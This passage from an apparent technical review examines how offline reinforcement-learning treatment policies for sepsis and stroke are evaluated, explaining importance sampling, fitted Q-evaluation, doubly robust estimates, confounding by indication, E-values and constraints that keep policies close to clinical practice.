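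In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues accepted that the no-drug policy scored well and gave the same explanation: the estimate excludes everyone who received a drug, which leaves only the healthiest patients. They denied that the AI Clinician had benefited from this bias. They argued that if the bias had been strong, the system would mostly have recommended no treatment, but it recommended vasopressors more often than clinicians gave them.

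Their explanation of the no-drug score is right, but the defence of the AI Clinician does not follow from it. The system derived its recommendations from a model of how patients move between states. The researchers used weighted importance sampling only afterwards, to choose among 500 versions and estimate the chosen version's value. A bias in that second stage could inflate the estimate without pushing the recommendations towards no treatment. It would have helped to know how many patients received most of the weight, how sick they were and how long they stayed. Gottesman and colleagues, who included three members of the AI Clinician team, had advised researchers in 2018 to always examine the weights. They had also found that a no-treatment policy scored higher than the others under one weighted estimator, so Jeter and colleagues' analysis is not the only evidence of the anomaly.

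Komorowski and colleagues had a stronger argument about the attempted replication. Jeter and colleagues had used a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both fluids and vasopressors. This excluded patients who never received a vasopressor, though whether to start one is among the hardest decisions in treating sepsis. Because the model and population differed, Jeter and colleagues' result cannot show that the original result fails to replicate.

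The group's other defence, the 5% support in 513 of the 750 states, is evidence against the claim that most recommendations were unheard of. It gives much less assurance about the whole courses of treatment that the weights depend on. Even if clinicians agreed with the policy 30% of the time at each of ten steps, fewer than 1 patient in 100,000 would have received the recommended treatment at every step.

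In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) later rebuilt the AI Clinician from its published code and looked for its most surprising recommendations. In 15 states, clinicians had chosen the recommended treatment at most 1% of the time. In one of these states, which appeared 632 times in the training data, clinicians most often gave 30 millilitres of fluid, enough to keep a drip open, and no vasopressor. The policy recommended 848 millilitres and a moderate vasopressor dose, a combination clinicians had chosen six times. One patient in that state was recovering well from heart surgery, and her doctors were already removing excess fluid. The model also predicted that some patients would leave intensive care within four hours of receiving a vasopressor, although doctors normally wean patients off the drug and watch them first.

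Ji and colleagues searched for extreme cases, so these cases do not show how the policy behaves for a typical patient. However, they show that a system can pass a filter for rare treatments and still make a recommendation based on a handful of examples.

The size of the claimed advantage is another reason for caution. Gottesman and colleagues suggest converting a policy's value back into mortality. If survival earns 100 and death −100, then approximately

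*V* ≈ γᵀ × 100 × (1 − 2*m*),

where *m* is mortality, *T* is the average number of steps and γ is the discount factor. For the AI Clinician γ was 0.99, and stays in the Boston data averaged about 14 steps. The clinicians' value of 56.9 then corresponds to a mortality of about 17%, close to the 16.4% hospital mortality in the test database. The AI Clinician's value of 84.5 corresponds to about 1%. If the patients who dominated the estimate had very short stays, discounting would matter less, but even with none at all the figure would be about 8%, or half the actual mortality.

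Komorowski and colleagues did not predict a reduction that large. They wrote that even a small percentage fall in mortality would save tens of thousands of lives a year, and that attempts to find new sepsis treatments had failed for over a decade. But because the estimate cannot be taken literally, it is also weak evidence that the policy is better at all.

Choosing the best of 500 versions adds more upward bias, because the chosen version's estimate is likely to be too high by luck. If 500 policies were equally good and their estimates had independent, normally distributed errors, the highest estimate would be about three standard errors too high on average. Komorowski and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing the version with the highest lower confidence limit and then testing it on a separate database. They also re-estimated the clinicians' policy in 500 ways. In 66.4% of these, the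 AI Clinician's lower limit was above the clinicians' upper limit, and in the rest the two ranges overlapped.

### Predicting outcomes instead of matching records

Fitted Q-evaluation avoids the need for matching records by learning to predict what would happen under the policy. It uses a version of the Bellman equation from the previous section, with the best next treatment replaced by whatever the policy would choose:

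*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + γ Σₛ′ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) Σₐ′ π_learned(*a*′ | *s*′) *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

The calculation starts with a rough guess for every *Q*. For each recorded step, it adds the reward the patient received to the current estimate of the next state's value if the policy is followed from there on. It then fits a statistical model to these totals and repeats these steps with the new estimates. After enough rounds, the estimates for the first decision reflect survival at the end of treatment. The policy's estimated value is the average prediction for patients in their first recorded state.

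The methods can give very different estimates. In the earlier example of two hospitals, the learned policy combined X's early norepinephrine with Y's sparing use of fluid. Fitted Q-evaluation would estimate 86% survival under that policy. Weighted importance sampling uses only the records of patients whose whole treatment matched the policy, and no stable patient's did. If both hospitals treated deteriorating patients alike, the only matching records are those of X's patients who got worse. Half of these patients survived, so the estimate is 50%.

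The 86% is right only if the two hospitals' stable patients are comparable, and fitted Q-evaluation would repeat any mistake the learning system made about whether they are. It also predicts the results of treatments that clinicians hardly ever gave, by extrapolating from other patients and doses. Fitted Q-evaluation is more stable than importance sampling when a policy diverges from the clinicians', as *Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness* (2026) notes, but its estimates can still be wrong, and the risk of error is greatest where the policy diverges most.

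Frost and colleagues measured how wrong such estimates can be, using 30 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes. A simulated clinician adjusted the patients' insulin at irregular times, and the researchers trained policies on the resulting records. In some versions of the experiment, they first grouped the records into intervals of two or four hours, as 43 of the 50 studies in their review had done in some form. They then ran each policy in the simulator and compared its performance with the prediction from fitted Q-evaluation.

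The predictions were reasonably accurate for policies trained on the original records. For policies trained on records grouped into time intervals, the predicted results were 1.5 to 3 times better than the actual ones. Every policy trained on four-hour intervals did worse than the simulated clinician. Grouping can make cause and effect appear reversed. If a nurse raises the insulin rate because glucose has jumped, and both events fall in the same interval, the jump may appear to follow the insulin. The evaluation used the same distorted records as the training, so it could not reveal the error. Sepsis studies commonly use four-hour intervals, as the AI Clinician did. The size of the problem in those studies is unknown, and Frost and colleagues caution that their simpler simulated patients may have exaggerated it.

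Doubly robust estimation combines prediction with reweighting. For a single decision,

*V̂*_DR = (1/*N*) Σᵢ [*V̂*(*s*ᵢ) + *w*ᵢ(*R*ᵢ − *Q̂*(*s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ))].

The first term is the predicted result under the policy. The second corrects it, using the difference between each patient's actual result and the result the model predicted for the treatment they received. Suppose the policy in the 100-patient example always gives norepinephrine, and the model predicts 75% survival. At that rate, 15 of the 20 patients who received it would survive, but only 14 did. Each of the 20 has a weight of 1/0.2 = 5, so the correction is 5 × (14 − 15) / 100, or −5 percentage points, which brings the estimate to 70%. Over a course of treatment, the method makes a similar correction at every step.

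The estimator is called doubly robust because, with enough data, its estimate is right if either the clinicians' probabilities or the model's predictions are right. Both can be wrong, and neither can correct for a reason for treatment that nobody recorded. When few records match the learned policy, the correction to the model's predictions depends on a few patients, and the estimate may keep most of the model's error. Gottesman and colleagues found that their learned policy seemed to beat the clinicians under a weighted doubly robust estimator, but the advantage disappeared when they used weighting without a model. They attributed the difference to the model's overly optimistic predictions. The estimate of 70 from the model alone would have meant that no patients died and that stays fell from 13 steps to fewer than six.

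### Which estimates to trust

An estimator that gets policies' values wrong may still help researchers choose between them if it ranks them correctly. Tang and Wiens tested this in a simulator of sepsis, where they could calculate every policy's true value. Each simulated patient had four vital signs, and some had diabetes. The available treatments were antibiotics, vasopressors and mechanical ventilation, each either on or off. Tang and Wiens trained 96 policies with different settings and estimated each one's value from 10,000 simulated patient records.

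Fitted Q-evaluation ranked the policies most accurately. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.89 with the true one, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Weighted importance sampling scored 0.74, and running the policies in a model learned from the records scored 0.66. The weighted doubly robust estimator came last, at 0.64, despite its theoretical appeal. The policy it ranked first was sometimes more than 0.5 worse than the best one, on a scale from −1 to 1. The values that the learning algorithm itself had assigned to its policies agreed much less with the true ranking, with a correlation below 0.3. All the main methods usually placed a near-best policy in their top five.

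These results come from unusually favourable conditions. The simulated clinicians chose treatments at random, so every treatment was well represented in the records and sicker patients were no more likely to receive any particular one. The records also contained the whole patient state. When Tang and Wiens simulated clinicians who nearly always made the best choice, policy selection became slightly worse. A good ranking also doesn't show whether a policy is better than the clinicians. A method that overestimated all 96 policies by the same amount would rank them perfectly, but might rate a policy above the clinicians when it is actually worse.

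Results from real sepsis records are less consistent. *Position* (2024), a paper calling for a reassessment of the field, reports more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on a public sepsis dataset. Learned policies' performance varied greatly with the evaluation measure and with how researchers defined states, actions and rewards. Random policies scored higher than learned ones under some combinations of these choices.

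One response is to use two estimators that tend to fail for different reasons. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (November 2026) did this with patients from the Boston database. In the policy it tested, a language model trained to imitate clinicians proposes doses, and a separate model picks the one with the highest estimated value. On 500 patients kept out of training, the doubly robust estimate for this policy was 0.214 higher than for the clinicians, on a scale from −1 to 1 (95% confidence interval 0.091 to 0.300). Fitted Q-evaluation also estimated a higher value for the policy. The researchers regard agreement between the two as more informative than either alone, because errors in the doubly robust estimate come mainly from unstable weights and those in fitted Q-evaluation mainly from extrapolation.

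Agreement between the two estimates rules out some errors, such as an advantage created entirely by a few heavily weighted patients. But the estimates are not independent, because the doubly robust estimator used the same fitted Q-evaluation models for its predictions. If those models overestimate the policy's value and the correction is weak, both estimates will be too high. Unrecorded differences between patients would also bias both estimates. The confidence interval treats the fitted models as fixed, so it leaves out uncertainty about the models.

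The estimated gain of 0.214 is also very large, corresponding to roughly 11 fewer deaths per 100 patients in a group where about 15 per 100 died. Even the lower end of the interval would mean about five fewer. An effect that large from adjusting two treatments would be remarkable, and two estimates built on the same predictions are not enough to establish it.

### Lower mortality when doses match

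Komorowski and colleagues also offered evidence that needed no weights. Patients whose doses matched the AI Clinician's recommendations had lower mortality. Vasopressor doses were very close to the recommendation 58% of the time, and fluid doses 36% of the time. Mortality rose as the average gap between the given and recommended doses widened in either direction, so the graph is U-shaped, with its lowest point at the recommended dose.

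Gottesman and colleagues showed that bad policies can produce the same curve, so the curve doesn't show that following the policy saves lives. They drew it for their own learned policy, one that chose doses at random and one that never gave any treatment. All three curves had a similar shape, and for vasopressors they were indistinguishable.

The reason is that doctors give higher doses to sicker patients. Suppose a policy recommends 0.1 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute for everyone. A mildly ill patient receives 0.05, which is 0.05 below the recommendation, and survives. A patient close to death receives 0.9, which is 0.8 above it, and dies. Across many such patients, mortality would rise with the distance from the recommendation, even though the recommendation doesn't depend on the patient's condition.

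The other side of the U can arise in a similar way. If a policy recommends high doses only for the sickest patients, they are the only ones who can receive far less than it recommends. Their mortality will be high whether or not the larger dose would have helped.

The way researchers group doses can make this worse. Gottesman and colleagues divided non-zero doses into four equally common ranges, as in the AI Clinician. Most patients received small doses and a few received very large ones, so the typical dose in every range but the highest was close to zero on the scale of the graph. So unless a policy recommended the highest range, the gap between the actual and recommended doses was almost the same as the actual dose, which mainly reflected how sick the patient was.

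Gottesman and colleagues advise against using these graphs as evidence. Drawing the same curve for a random policy is at least a quick way to expose a misleading graph. A fair comparison would need patients who were equally sick when their doctors chose the dose, and the records may not contain enough information to identify them.

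## When apparent improvement comes from differences between patients

If sicker patients tend to get one treatment and healthier patients another, the two groups will have different outcomes even when the treatments work equally well. This is called confounding by indication, and it can make a learned policy appear to save lives when the policy only recommends the treatment that doctors give to patients who are likely to survive anyway.

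Imagine 1,000 patients, half mildly ill and half severely ill. Whether they receive treatment A or B, 10% of the mildly ill patients and 30% of the severely ill patients die. Clinicians give B to 80% of the mildly ill patients and 20% of the severely ill ones, and the records do not include severity.

| Treatment | Mild patients | Severe patients | Deaths | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 400 | 10 + 120 = 130 | 26% |
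| B | 400 | 100 | 40 + 30 = 70 | 14% |
| All patients | 500 | 500 | 200 | 20% |

A system trained on these records would recommend B for everyone. This policy's estimated mortality is 14%, compared with 20% under the clinicians, an apparent saving of 60 lives per 1,000 patients. Its true mortality is 20%, because the choice of treatment does not affect mortality.

A harmful policy can look good in the same way. Suppose B raises mortality by three percentage points in both groups. Recorded mortality would then be 17% with B and 21.5% overall, so giving everyone B would still look like an improvement, even though it would raise mortality to 23%.

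The evaluation methods described earlier reproduce the error. Clinicians gave B to half of all patients, so importance sampling counts each of those patients twice, and 70 deaths become 140 per 1,000, or 14%. Fitted Q-evaluation also predicts 14%, since that is what happened to the patients who received B. If the records did include severity, each mild patient on B would have a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25 and each severe one a weight of 1/0.2 = 5. The estimate would then be right:

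(40 × 1.25 + 30 × 5) / 1,000 = 20%.

The policy ignores severity here, but evaluating it still requires severity data. *Reinforcement Learning Under Runtime Confounding* (Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, 2026) studies policies that cannot use some of the recorded information once deployed, for example because rules forbid profiling patients by income. Analysts commonly discard such information from the start. The paper shows that this generally biases the estimate if the information influenced both treatment and outcome, and that analysts should keep it when calculating the clinicians' treatment probabilities.

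More records of the same kind would not correct the estimate. With 1,000 patients, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in mortality between A and B runs from about 7 to 17 percentage points. With 100,000 patients, it runs from 11.5 to 12.5. The true difference is zero, so the extra data narrow the interval around a wrong estimate.

A statistical test can't reveal the problem either, because the same table could come from a hospital where all patients are equally ill and B really does cut mortality from 26% to 14%. Gottesman and colleagues point out that no statistical check can establish that the records contain every confounder, so researchers must use clinical knowledge to judge whether an important one is missing.

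The error can also grow with each decision. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2019) describes a case in which treatment has no effect and half of all patients will do well regardless. Suppose that at each step, clinicians give a drug to 59% of the patients who will do well and 41% of the rest, based on something they do not record. After one decision, 59% of the treated patients do well. Among patients who receive the drug five times in a row, 85% do well, and among those who receive it ten times in a row, 97% do. However many records there are, always giving the drug over ten decisions will appear to succeed 97% of the time and never giving it 3% of the time, although the true rate for both policies is 50%.

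### When the doctor knows more than the record

Namkoong and colleagues give undiagnosed heart failure as an example of something that affects treatment but is missing from the record. It can delay the recognition of sepsis and therefore the first dose of antibiotics. Patients treated late may do badly partly because of their heart failure, which makes the delay look more harmful than it was.

Such knowledge can also make a departure a mistake. Suppose that half of the patients with the same recorded state as the woman in the opening case have fluid in their lungs, which doctors notice at the bedside but do not record. Mortality is as follows:

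| | More norepinephrine | More fluid |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid in the lungs | 25% | 40% |
| Clear lungs | 30% | 20% |

The doctors give norepinephrine to patients with fluid in their lungs and intravenous fluid to everyone else. The records show 25% mortality with norepinephrine and 20% with intravenous fluid, for an overall mortality of 22.5%. A system that learned from these records would recommend intravenous fluid for everyone and predict 20% mortality, but actual mortality would be 30%. The system would depart from the doctors' choices only for patients with fluid in their lungs, and it would be wrong every time.

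A randomised trial would remove the confounding, but the doctors would still do better than a policy that ignores the lungs. The trial would correctly find 27.5% mortality with norepinephrine and 30% with fluid, so the best such policy is to give everyone norepinephrine. This leads to five more deaths per 100 patients than the doctors' own choices. *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes* (Laurendeau, Sarvet and Stensrud, 2026) makes the general point that even the best policy from a large, perfectly run trial can do worse than clinicians who have relevant information the trial did not record.

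They propose letting clinicians treat each patient until switching to a learned policy would give a better expected result. The policy then takes into account the clinicians' choices up to that point, because they carry information about the patient. In the example above, a doctor who plans to give norepinephrine has revealed that the patient's lungs contain fluid. *Blessing from Human-AI Interaction* (2022) uses the same idea in a policy that receives the human's choice as an input.

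If all the quantities were known, the best combination would do at least as well as the clinicians or the policy alone, because always following one of them is itself a possible combination. When the quantities are estimated from limited data, the chosen combination could do worse. The information may also be hard to collect. Laurendeau and colleagues note that trials of treatment sequences do not normally record what the doctor would have done, and that doctors have little reason to think carefully about their answer if an algorithm will decide anyway.

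### Minimal treatment for the sickest patients

When Gottesman and colleagues trained policies on sepsis records, the policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with very high organ failure scores, which makes little clinical sense. Most such patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died because they were so ill. The records included almost no equally sick patients who had gone untreated, so the algorithm rated an option doctors had rarely or never tried as potentially better than treatments with known poor results.

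Suppose 500 patients have the highest severity scores, and 498 of them receive high doses, of whom half die. If the other two receive almost no treatment and both survive, the records show 100% survival with almost no treatment. If there were no untreated patients, a statistical model would have to extrapolate, perhaps from mild cases who needed little treatment and recovered. *How Consistent Are Clinicians?* (Park, Sivaraman and Perer, 2024) cites a similar explanation by Jeter and colleagues, who suggested that common treatments for the severely ill have consistently low estimated values, while rarer ones can have high but unreliable values.

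A policy with this fault could still recommend vasopressors more often than clinicians do across all patients. Komorowski and colleagues defended the AI Clinician by citing its higher overall rate of vasopressor use, but that rate does not rule out undertreatment of the sickest patients.

Gottesman and colleagues saw the opposite error in a policy that could decide only when to put patients on a ventilator. It recommended ventilation noticeably more often than clinicians did, because it had learned to identify patients who needed more care and ventilation was the only care it could recommend. The excess disappeared when the policy could also choose fluids and vasopressors.

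Even if the records contain severity, a system can lose that information when it condenses a patient's history into a state. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 clusters, learned a policy, and then repeated this from different random starting points. On average, the new policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices, and this fell to 14% with 200 clusters. If a cluster mixes patients of different severity, confounding by indication returns within that cluster.

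Differences between patients may also affect outcomes much more than the treatment choices do. Park and colleagues trained models on records from 33,779 patients to predict how sepsis would progress over the next 6 to 18 hours. Giving the models the fluid and vasopressor doses that patients would receive barely improved the predictions. Park and colleagues suggest that unrecorded patient factors or chance may explain more of the variation in outcomes than dosing does, though they acknowledge that their models may not have used the treatment data well. The models also predicted severity scores rather than survival. If Park and colleagues are right about the doses, even a little confounding could outweigh the real treatment effect that policy learning is meant to detect.

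### An apparent gain in stroke treatment

*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, by Kihun Rhee of the medical AI company JLK, examines an apparent gain in real patient records and tests whether it remains after adjusting for prognosis. The patients had had an ischaemic stroke, in which a blocked artery cuts off blood to part of the brain, and their doctors had to choose drugs to prevent another. Rhee sorted the prescriptions into six options, such as two antiplatelet drugs together or an anticoagulant with a statin, and modelled one choice in the acute phase and another at discharge.

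The data came from a registry of 129,033 patients at 20 South Korean hospitals. The main analysis used 44,894 patients admitted after national guidelines changed in 2018. The final reward depended on disability three months after the stroke, measured on a scale from 0 to 6, where 6 means death. Rhee divided the score by six, so a one-point improvement raises the reward by about 0.167.

Rhee tested five families of learning algorithm and 14 reward designs, though not every combination. In a first comparison under a common reward, none of the five families showed evidence of a gain over the physicians. Rhee then took one algorithm and varied the reward, using fitted Q-evaluation to estimate the gain:

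| Reward | Patients | Estimated gain | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disability at three months | 44,894 | +0.0069 | 0.048 |
| The same, with a penalty for early worsening | 44,894 | +0.0101 | 0.0002 |
| Disability relative to prognosis | 44,894 | +0.0033 | 0.132 |
| Disability and early worsening, both relative to prognosis | 44,894 | +0.0025 | 0.291 |
| Disability at one year | 35,744 | +0.0133 | 0.001 |
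| Disability at one year relative to prognosis | 35,744 | −0.0004 | 0.843 |

To adjust for prognosis, Rhee trained a model to predict each patient's disability from baseline information but not treatment. The predictions explained 70% of the variation in disability at three months. The new reward was the difference between the predicted and actual scores, so it was positive only when a patient did better than expected. Rhee adjusted the penalty for early worsening in the same way.

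In the example at the start of this section, survival was 86% with B and 74% with A. These were also the rates expected from each group's mix of mild and severe patients, so a reward measured relative to prognosis would show no advantage for B.

The raw outcome largely reflects how ill the patient was to begin with, and an evaluation may wrongly count that as an effect of treatment. Rhee calls this reward-embedded confounding.

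In an exact evaluation, however, adjusting the reward would not change the comparison. Both policies would treat the same patients, so the adjustment would shift their values by the same amount, *b*:

[*V*(π_learned) + *b*] − [*V*(π_clinicians) + *b*] = *V*(π_learned) − *V*(π_clinicians).

The estimated gain did change, which suggests that fitted Q-evaluation had not fully separated prognosis from the effects of treatment. But the adjusted reward also left out the standard reward's penalty for death and bonus for very good recovery, and Rhee trained a separate policy for each reward. These differences could account for some of the change.

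The estimates were also erratic. When Rhee adjusted only the final outcome and kept the raw penalty for early worsening, the apparent gain of 0.0101 became a loss of 0.0065. This is good evidence that the original gain was fragile, but not that confounding caused all of it. Rhee likewise describes the adjusted rewards as a diagnostic test, not a way to measure the benefit of treatment.

The adjustment could also hide a real benefit. If patients with certain characteristics usually receive an effective drug, a model may attribute their good outcomes to those characteristics. Rhee estimated that at most 27% of a treatment effect would disappear this way. Correcting for a 27% loss would raise the estimate from 0.0033 to about 0.0045, still less than 3% of a point on the disability scale. Even the largest three-month gain, 0.0101, was about 6% of a point.

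Analyses without reinforcement learning had similar results. The estimated benefit of statins fell by 75% after the same adjustment. None of the three drug comparisons Rhee examined showed a significant reduction in further ischaemic strokes. Among patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause clots, the rate of recurrent strokes of any kind was one percentage point higher in those who received anticoagulants, even after statistical adjustment. Rhee warns against concluding that the drugs caused this difference. The patients who received anticoagulants had more severe strokes to begin with, and only 527 patients were available for comparison.

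Rhee also compared the values that the learning algorithms assigned to their own policies with estimates from fitted Q-evaluation. Across about 450 training runs, the algorithms' own values were 5 to 131 times higher. Picking the treatment with the highest estimated value tends to select treatments whose values were overestimated by chance, just as picking the best of 500 policies does. The true values are unknown, so these ratios only compare two estimates. They also don't apply to the AI Clinician's main result, which came from weighted importance sampling.

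The study was also limited to one registry of specialist hospitals that followed guidelines closely, which left little room for a policy to improve on their care. About 98% of the recorded features were the same at both decisions, so there was hardly a sequence to optimise. Disability at three months is a weak measure of drugs whose main purpose is to prevent another stroke. The adjusted result does not rule out a benefit smaller than about 0.006.

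### What an E-value measures

The gain of 0.0101 had passed a common check for hidden confounding. VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, introduced the E-value to show how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to explain away a result. For a risk ratio RR above 1, it is

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

In the opening example, mortality is 26% with A and 14% with B, so RR is 1.86 and the E-value is 3.1. A hidden factor could explain the whole difference if it were 3.1 times as common among patients on A and multiplied the risk of death by 3.1. A weaker link with one can be offset by a stronger link with the other. Severity is four times as common among patients on A and triples mortality. By VanderWeele and Ding's formula, it could create a risk ratio of up to

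(3 × 4) / (3 + 4 − 1) = 2,

which is more than enough.

VanderWeele and Ding observe that factors that double or triple both the chance of treatment and the risk of the outcome are uncommon in biomedical research. Severity of illness may well be one of them when doctors decide how aggressively to treat.

The gain of 0.0101 disappeared even though Rhee calculated an E-value of 18.37 for it, which would seem too high for any plausible hidden factor to explain the gain. Rhee's explanation is that an E-value concerns factors missing from the records. Baseline severity was in the records, and it distorted the estimate through the reward.

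Rhee's E-value calculation is also a problem. Rhee obtained the risk ratio from the estimated gain divided by its standard error. Standard errors shrink as data accumulate, so this method can give a small but precisely measured effect a very large E-value. The E-value for the same gain ranges from 18 to 302, depending on how many of the 15 repeated evaluations count as independent. Rhee acknowledges that the conversion is non-standard and probably gives values that are too high.

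VanderWeele and Ding intended the E-value to depend on the size of an effect, so that it would not keep rising as the sample grew. For outcomes measured on a scale, they suggest the approximation RR ≈ exp(0.91 × *d*), where *d* is the effect divided by the outcome's standard deviation. Disability scores in the registry had a standard deviation of 1.7 points, or about 0.28 on the reward's scale. This makes *d* about 0.036 and the E-value about 1.2. The conversion is rough because the reward had other components, but unlike Rhee's version, the usual calculation suggests that quite weak hidden confounding could explain the gain.

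### Bounding the effect of hidden differences

Another approach is to assume a limit on hidden confounding and calculate the best and worst results a policy could have within it. Namkoong and colleagues express the limit as a number Γ. Take two patients with identical records, *h*, but different hidden factors, *u* and *u*′. Their odds of receiving treatment *a* instead of *a*′ can differ by at most a factor of Γ:

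[π(*a* | *h*, *u*) / π(*a*′ | *h*, *u*)] ÷ [π(*a* | *h*, *u*′) / π(*a*′ | *h*, *u*′)] ≤ Γ.

If Γ is 1, hidden factors have no influence on treatment. In the opening example, the odds of receiving B are 4 to 1 for a mild patient and 1 to 4 for a severe one, so Γ is 16.

Suppose an analyst who knows nothing about severity assumes that Γ is at most 2. The patients who received A might have done worse on B than those who actually received it, but under this assumption their odds of dying would be at most twice as high. The observed odds on B are 14/86, or 0.163. Doubling them gives 0.326, which corresponds to a mortality of 24.6%. Each treatment went to half of the patients, so if everyone received B, mortality would be at most

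(14% + 24.6%) / 2 = 19.3%.

Halving the odds instead gives a minimum of 10.8%. The whole range is below the clinicians' 20%, so giving everyone B still looks better. If Γ can be as high as 3, the range widens to between 9.6% and 23.4%, and the policy might do harm. The conclusion is no longer secure once Γ reaches about 2.2, a threshold that Namkoong and colleagues call the design sensitivity.

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, treats a narrow range as a sign that the estimate is trustworthy despite the confounding. That holds only if the assumed limit is right. In this example, an analyst who assumed a limit of 2, when the true figure is 16, would be falsely reassured. Analysts cannot determine the right limit from the records, and Namkoong and colleagues recommend asking the doctors who make the decisions.

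For a series of decisions, the range can quickly become too wide to be useful, because small hidden influences at each step can compound into a large error. Namkoong and colleagues therefore developed a method for cases in which hidden factors affect only one decision. They tested it in a sepsis simulator with up to five decisions, where unrecorded factors influenced whether patients received antibiotics at the start and the true Γ was 5. Until the assumed Γ reached 5.6, their method could show that giving antibiotics immediately was better than withholding them. A simpler bound could no longer show this at 1.75.

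The assumption that a hidden factor affects only one decision is plausible for the first dose of antibiotics if later care follows a protocol. It is less plausible for fluids and vasopressors, because a doctor can reassess the patient before every change of dose. The method also needs enough patients who received the treatments in question, and Namkoong and colleagues found that this became a problem beyond about ten decisions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes later bounds for sequential decisions, including one that assumes the hidden factor has no memory from one step to the next. A patient's frailty would violate that assumption because it persists throughout treatment.

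Researchers can also use such limits when they train a policy. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that can choose the policy with the best worst-case improvement under an assumed limit on hidden confounding. In the opening example, if Γ could be as high as 3, giving everyone B might raise mortality from 20% to 23.4%, so such a method would not choose that policy over current practice.

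## Limiting how far a policy may depart from practice

A policy that always made the same choices as clinicians would be easy to evaluate, because every record would show its results, but it could not improve on their care. Each departure from their choices is a chance to do better, but it also leaves fewer records for evaluating the policy.

Several training methods limit how far a policy can depart from clinical practice. The strictest allow only treatments that clinicians already choose often. Looser methods allow a departure where the records seem to provide enough evidence for it, or make unusual treatments harder to recommend without ruling them out. Another approach offers several treatments and lets the clinician choose.

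### Recommending common treatments

Matsson, Litman and Johansson propose a cautious form of behaviour cloning in *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (2025). They train a decision tree to predict which treatment clinicians will choose. The tree sorts patients into groups using simple questions, such as which drug they took last, so a doctor can see why a patient is in a given group. The policy then recommends the most common treatment in that group, or the *k* most common in the proportions that clinicians use them.

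Suppose that clinicians choose four treatments 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of the time, and that 1,000 patients each have six independent treatment decisions. If a policy allows only the most common treatment, about 16 patients will have received an allowed treatment at all six decisions (1,000 × 0.5⁶). This rises to about 262 if the policy allows the top two treatments and 735 if it allows the top three. Allowing more treatments makes the policy easier to test and more like ordinary care.

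A variant also uses outcomes, recommending whichever of the *k* most common treatments in the patient's group had the best average result. Unlike copying the most common choice, this could correct a mistake made by most clinicians, provided that the patients who received each treatment were comparable.

Matsson and colleagues tested these policies on sepsis records from the Boston database. They used weighted importance sampling to estimate each policy's value on a scale from −100 to 100, and repeated the analysis on 50 random splits of the data, each with 2,297 patients in the test set.

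| Policy | Estimated value | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 71.6 | 2,297 |
| Commonest treatment | 74.1 | 64 |
| Three commonest treatments | 75.1 | 629 |
| Best outcome among two commonest | 80.7 | 16 |
| Best outcome among three commonest | 85.3 | 7 |
| Deep Q-learning, without constraints | 89.3 | 1.7 |
| Random treatment | 97.9 | 1.6 |

Choosing treatments at random scored highest, which shows that the estimates in the bottom rows mean little. When one or two patients carry nearly all the weight, the estimate will usually be close to 100 because most patients survive. The estimate for the three most common treatments is much better supported. It corresponds to roughly two fewer deaths per 100 patients, a more believable gain than those the AI Clinician and similar policies seemed to offer.

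Results were clearer in rheumatoid arthritis, a chronic joint disease in which clinicians make decisions months apart and patients often stay on the same drug. The policy of recommending the most common treatment had an effective sample size of 406, compared with 779 for the clinicians' own policy, and an estimated improvement of 1.8 points per visit on a disease activity score, where 10 separates low from moderate activity. The two policies' ranges did not overlap, but they covered only the middle half of results across the 50 splits, so they are narrower than 95% confidence intervals.

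### Copying clinicians where records are sparse

A limit based on popularity rules out an uncommon treatment even if thousands of patients have received it. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, base the limit on the number of examples instead. If clinicians gave treatment *a* in state *s* fewer than *N*_min times, the learned policy must use it exactly as often as they did:

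π_learned(*a* | *s*) = π_clinicians(*a* | *s*) if *N*(*s*, *a*) < *N*_min.

The policy can redistribute the remaining probability, and gives all of it to the best of the treatments that reach the threshold. In this invented example, 100 patients were in the same state and the threshold is 25:

| Treatment | Patients | Survival | Clinicians' policy | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 50% | 10% | 10% |
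| B | 40 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| C | 30 | 70% | 30% | 70% |
| D | 20 | 80% | 20% | 20% |

Only B and C reach the threshold, so the policy moves B's share to C, which raises expected survival from 66% to 70%. An unconstrained policy would always give D, and its estimated survival would be 80%, but that estimate is based on only 20 patients and has a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 94%. Lowering the threshold to 15 would let the policy give D 90% of the time. If the threshold were raised to 35, only B would reach it, so the policy would have no treatment to replace B with and would be identical to the clinicians'.

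Laroche and colleagues also describe a looser version, in which the policy may use a rare treatment less often than clinicians do but not more often. In the example, the policy would then drop A as well, raising expected survival to 72%.

For the stricter version, they prove that with probability 1 − δ the learned policy's true value is at most ζ below the clinicians', where

ζ = [4*V*_max / (1 − γ)] × √[(2 / *N*_min) × ln(2|*S*||*A*|2^|*S*| / δ)] − estimated gain.

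*V*_max is the largest possible total reward, and |*S*| and |*A*| are the numbers of states and treatments. The AI Clinician has 750 states, 25 treatments, a maximum reward of 100 and a discount factor of 0.99. With these values and 95% confidence, the first term falls to 10 points only if the threshold is about 17 billion examples of a treatment in a state. The AI Clinician's training records contained about 200,000 steps in total. The theorem therefore gives no practical assurance at the thresholds of 5 to 20 that researchers use, and the support for those thresholds comes from experiments.

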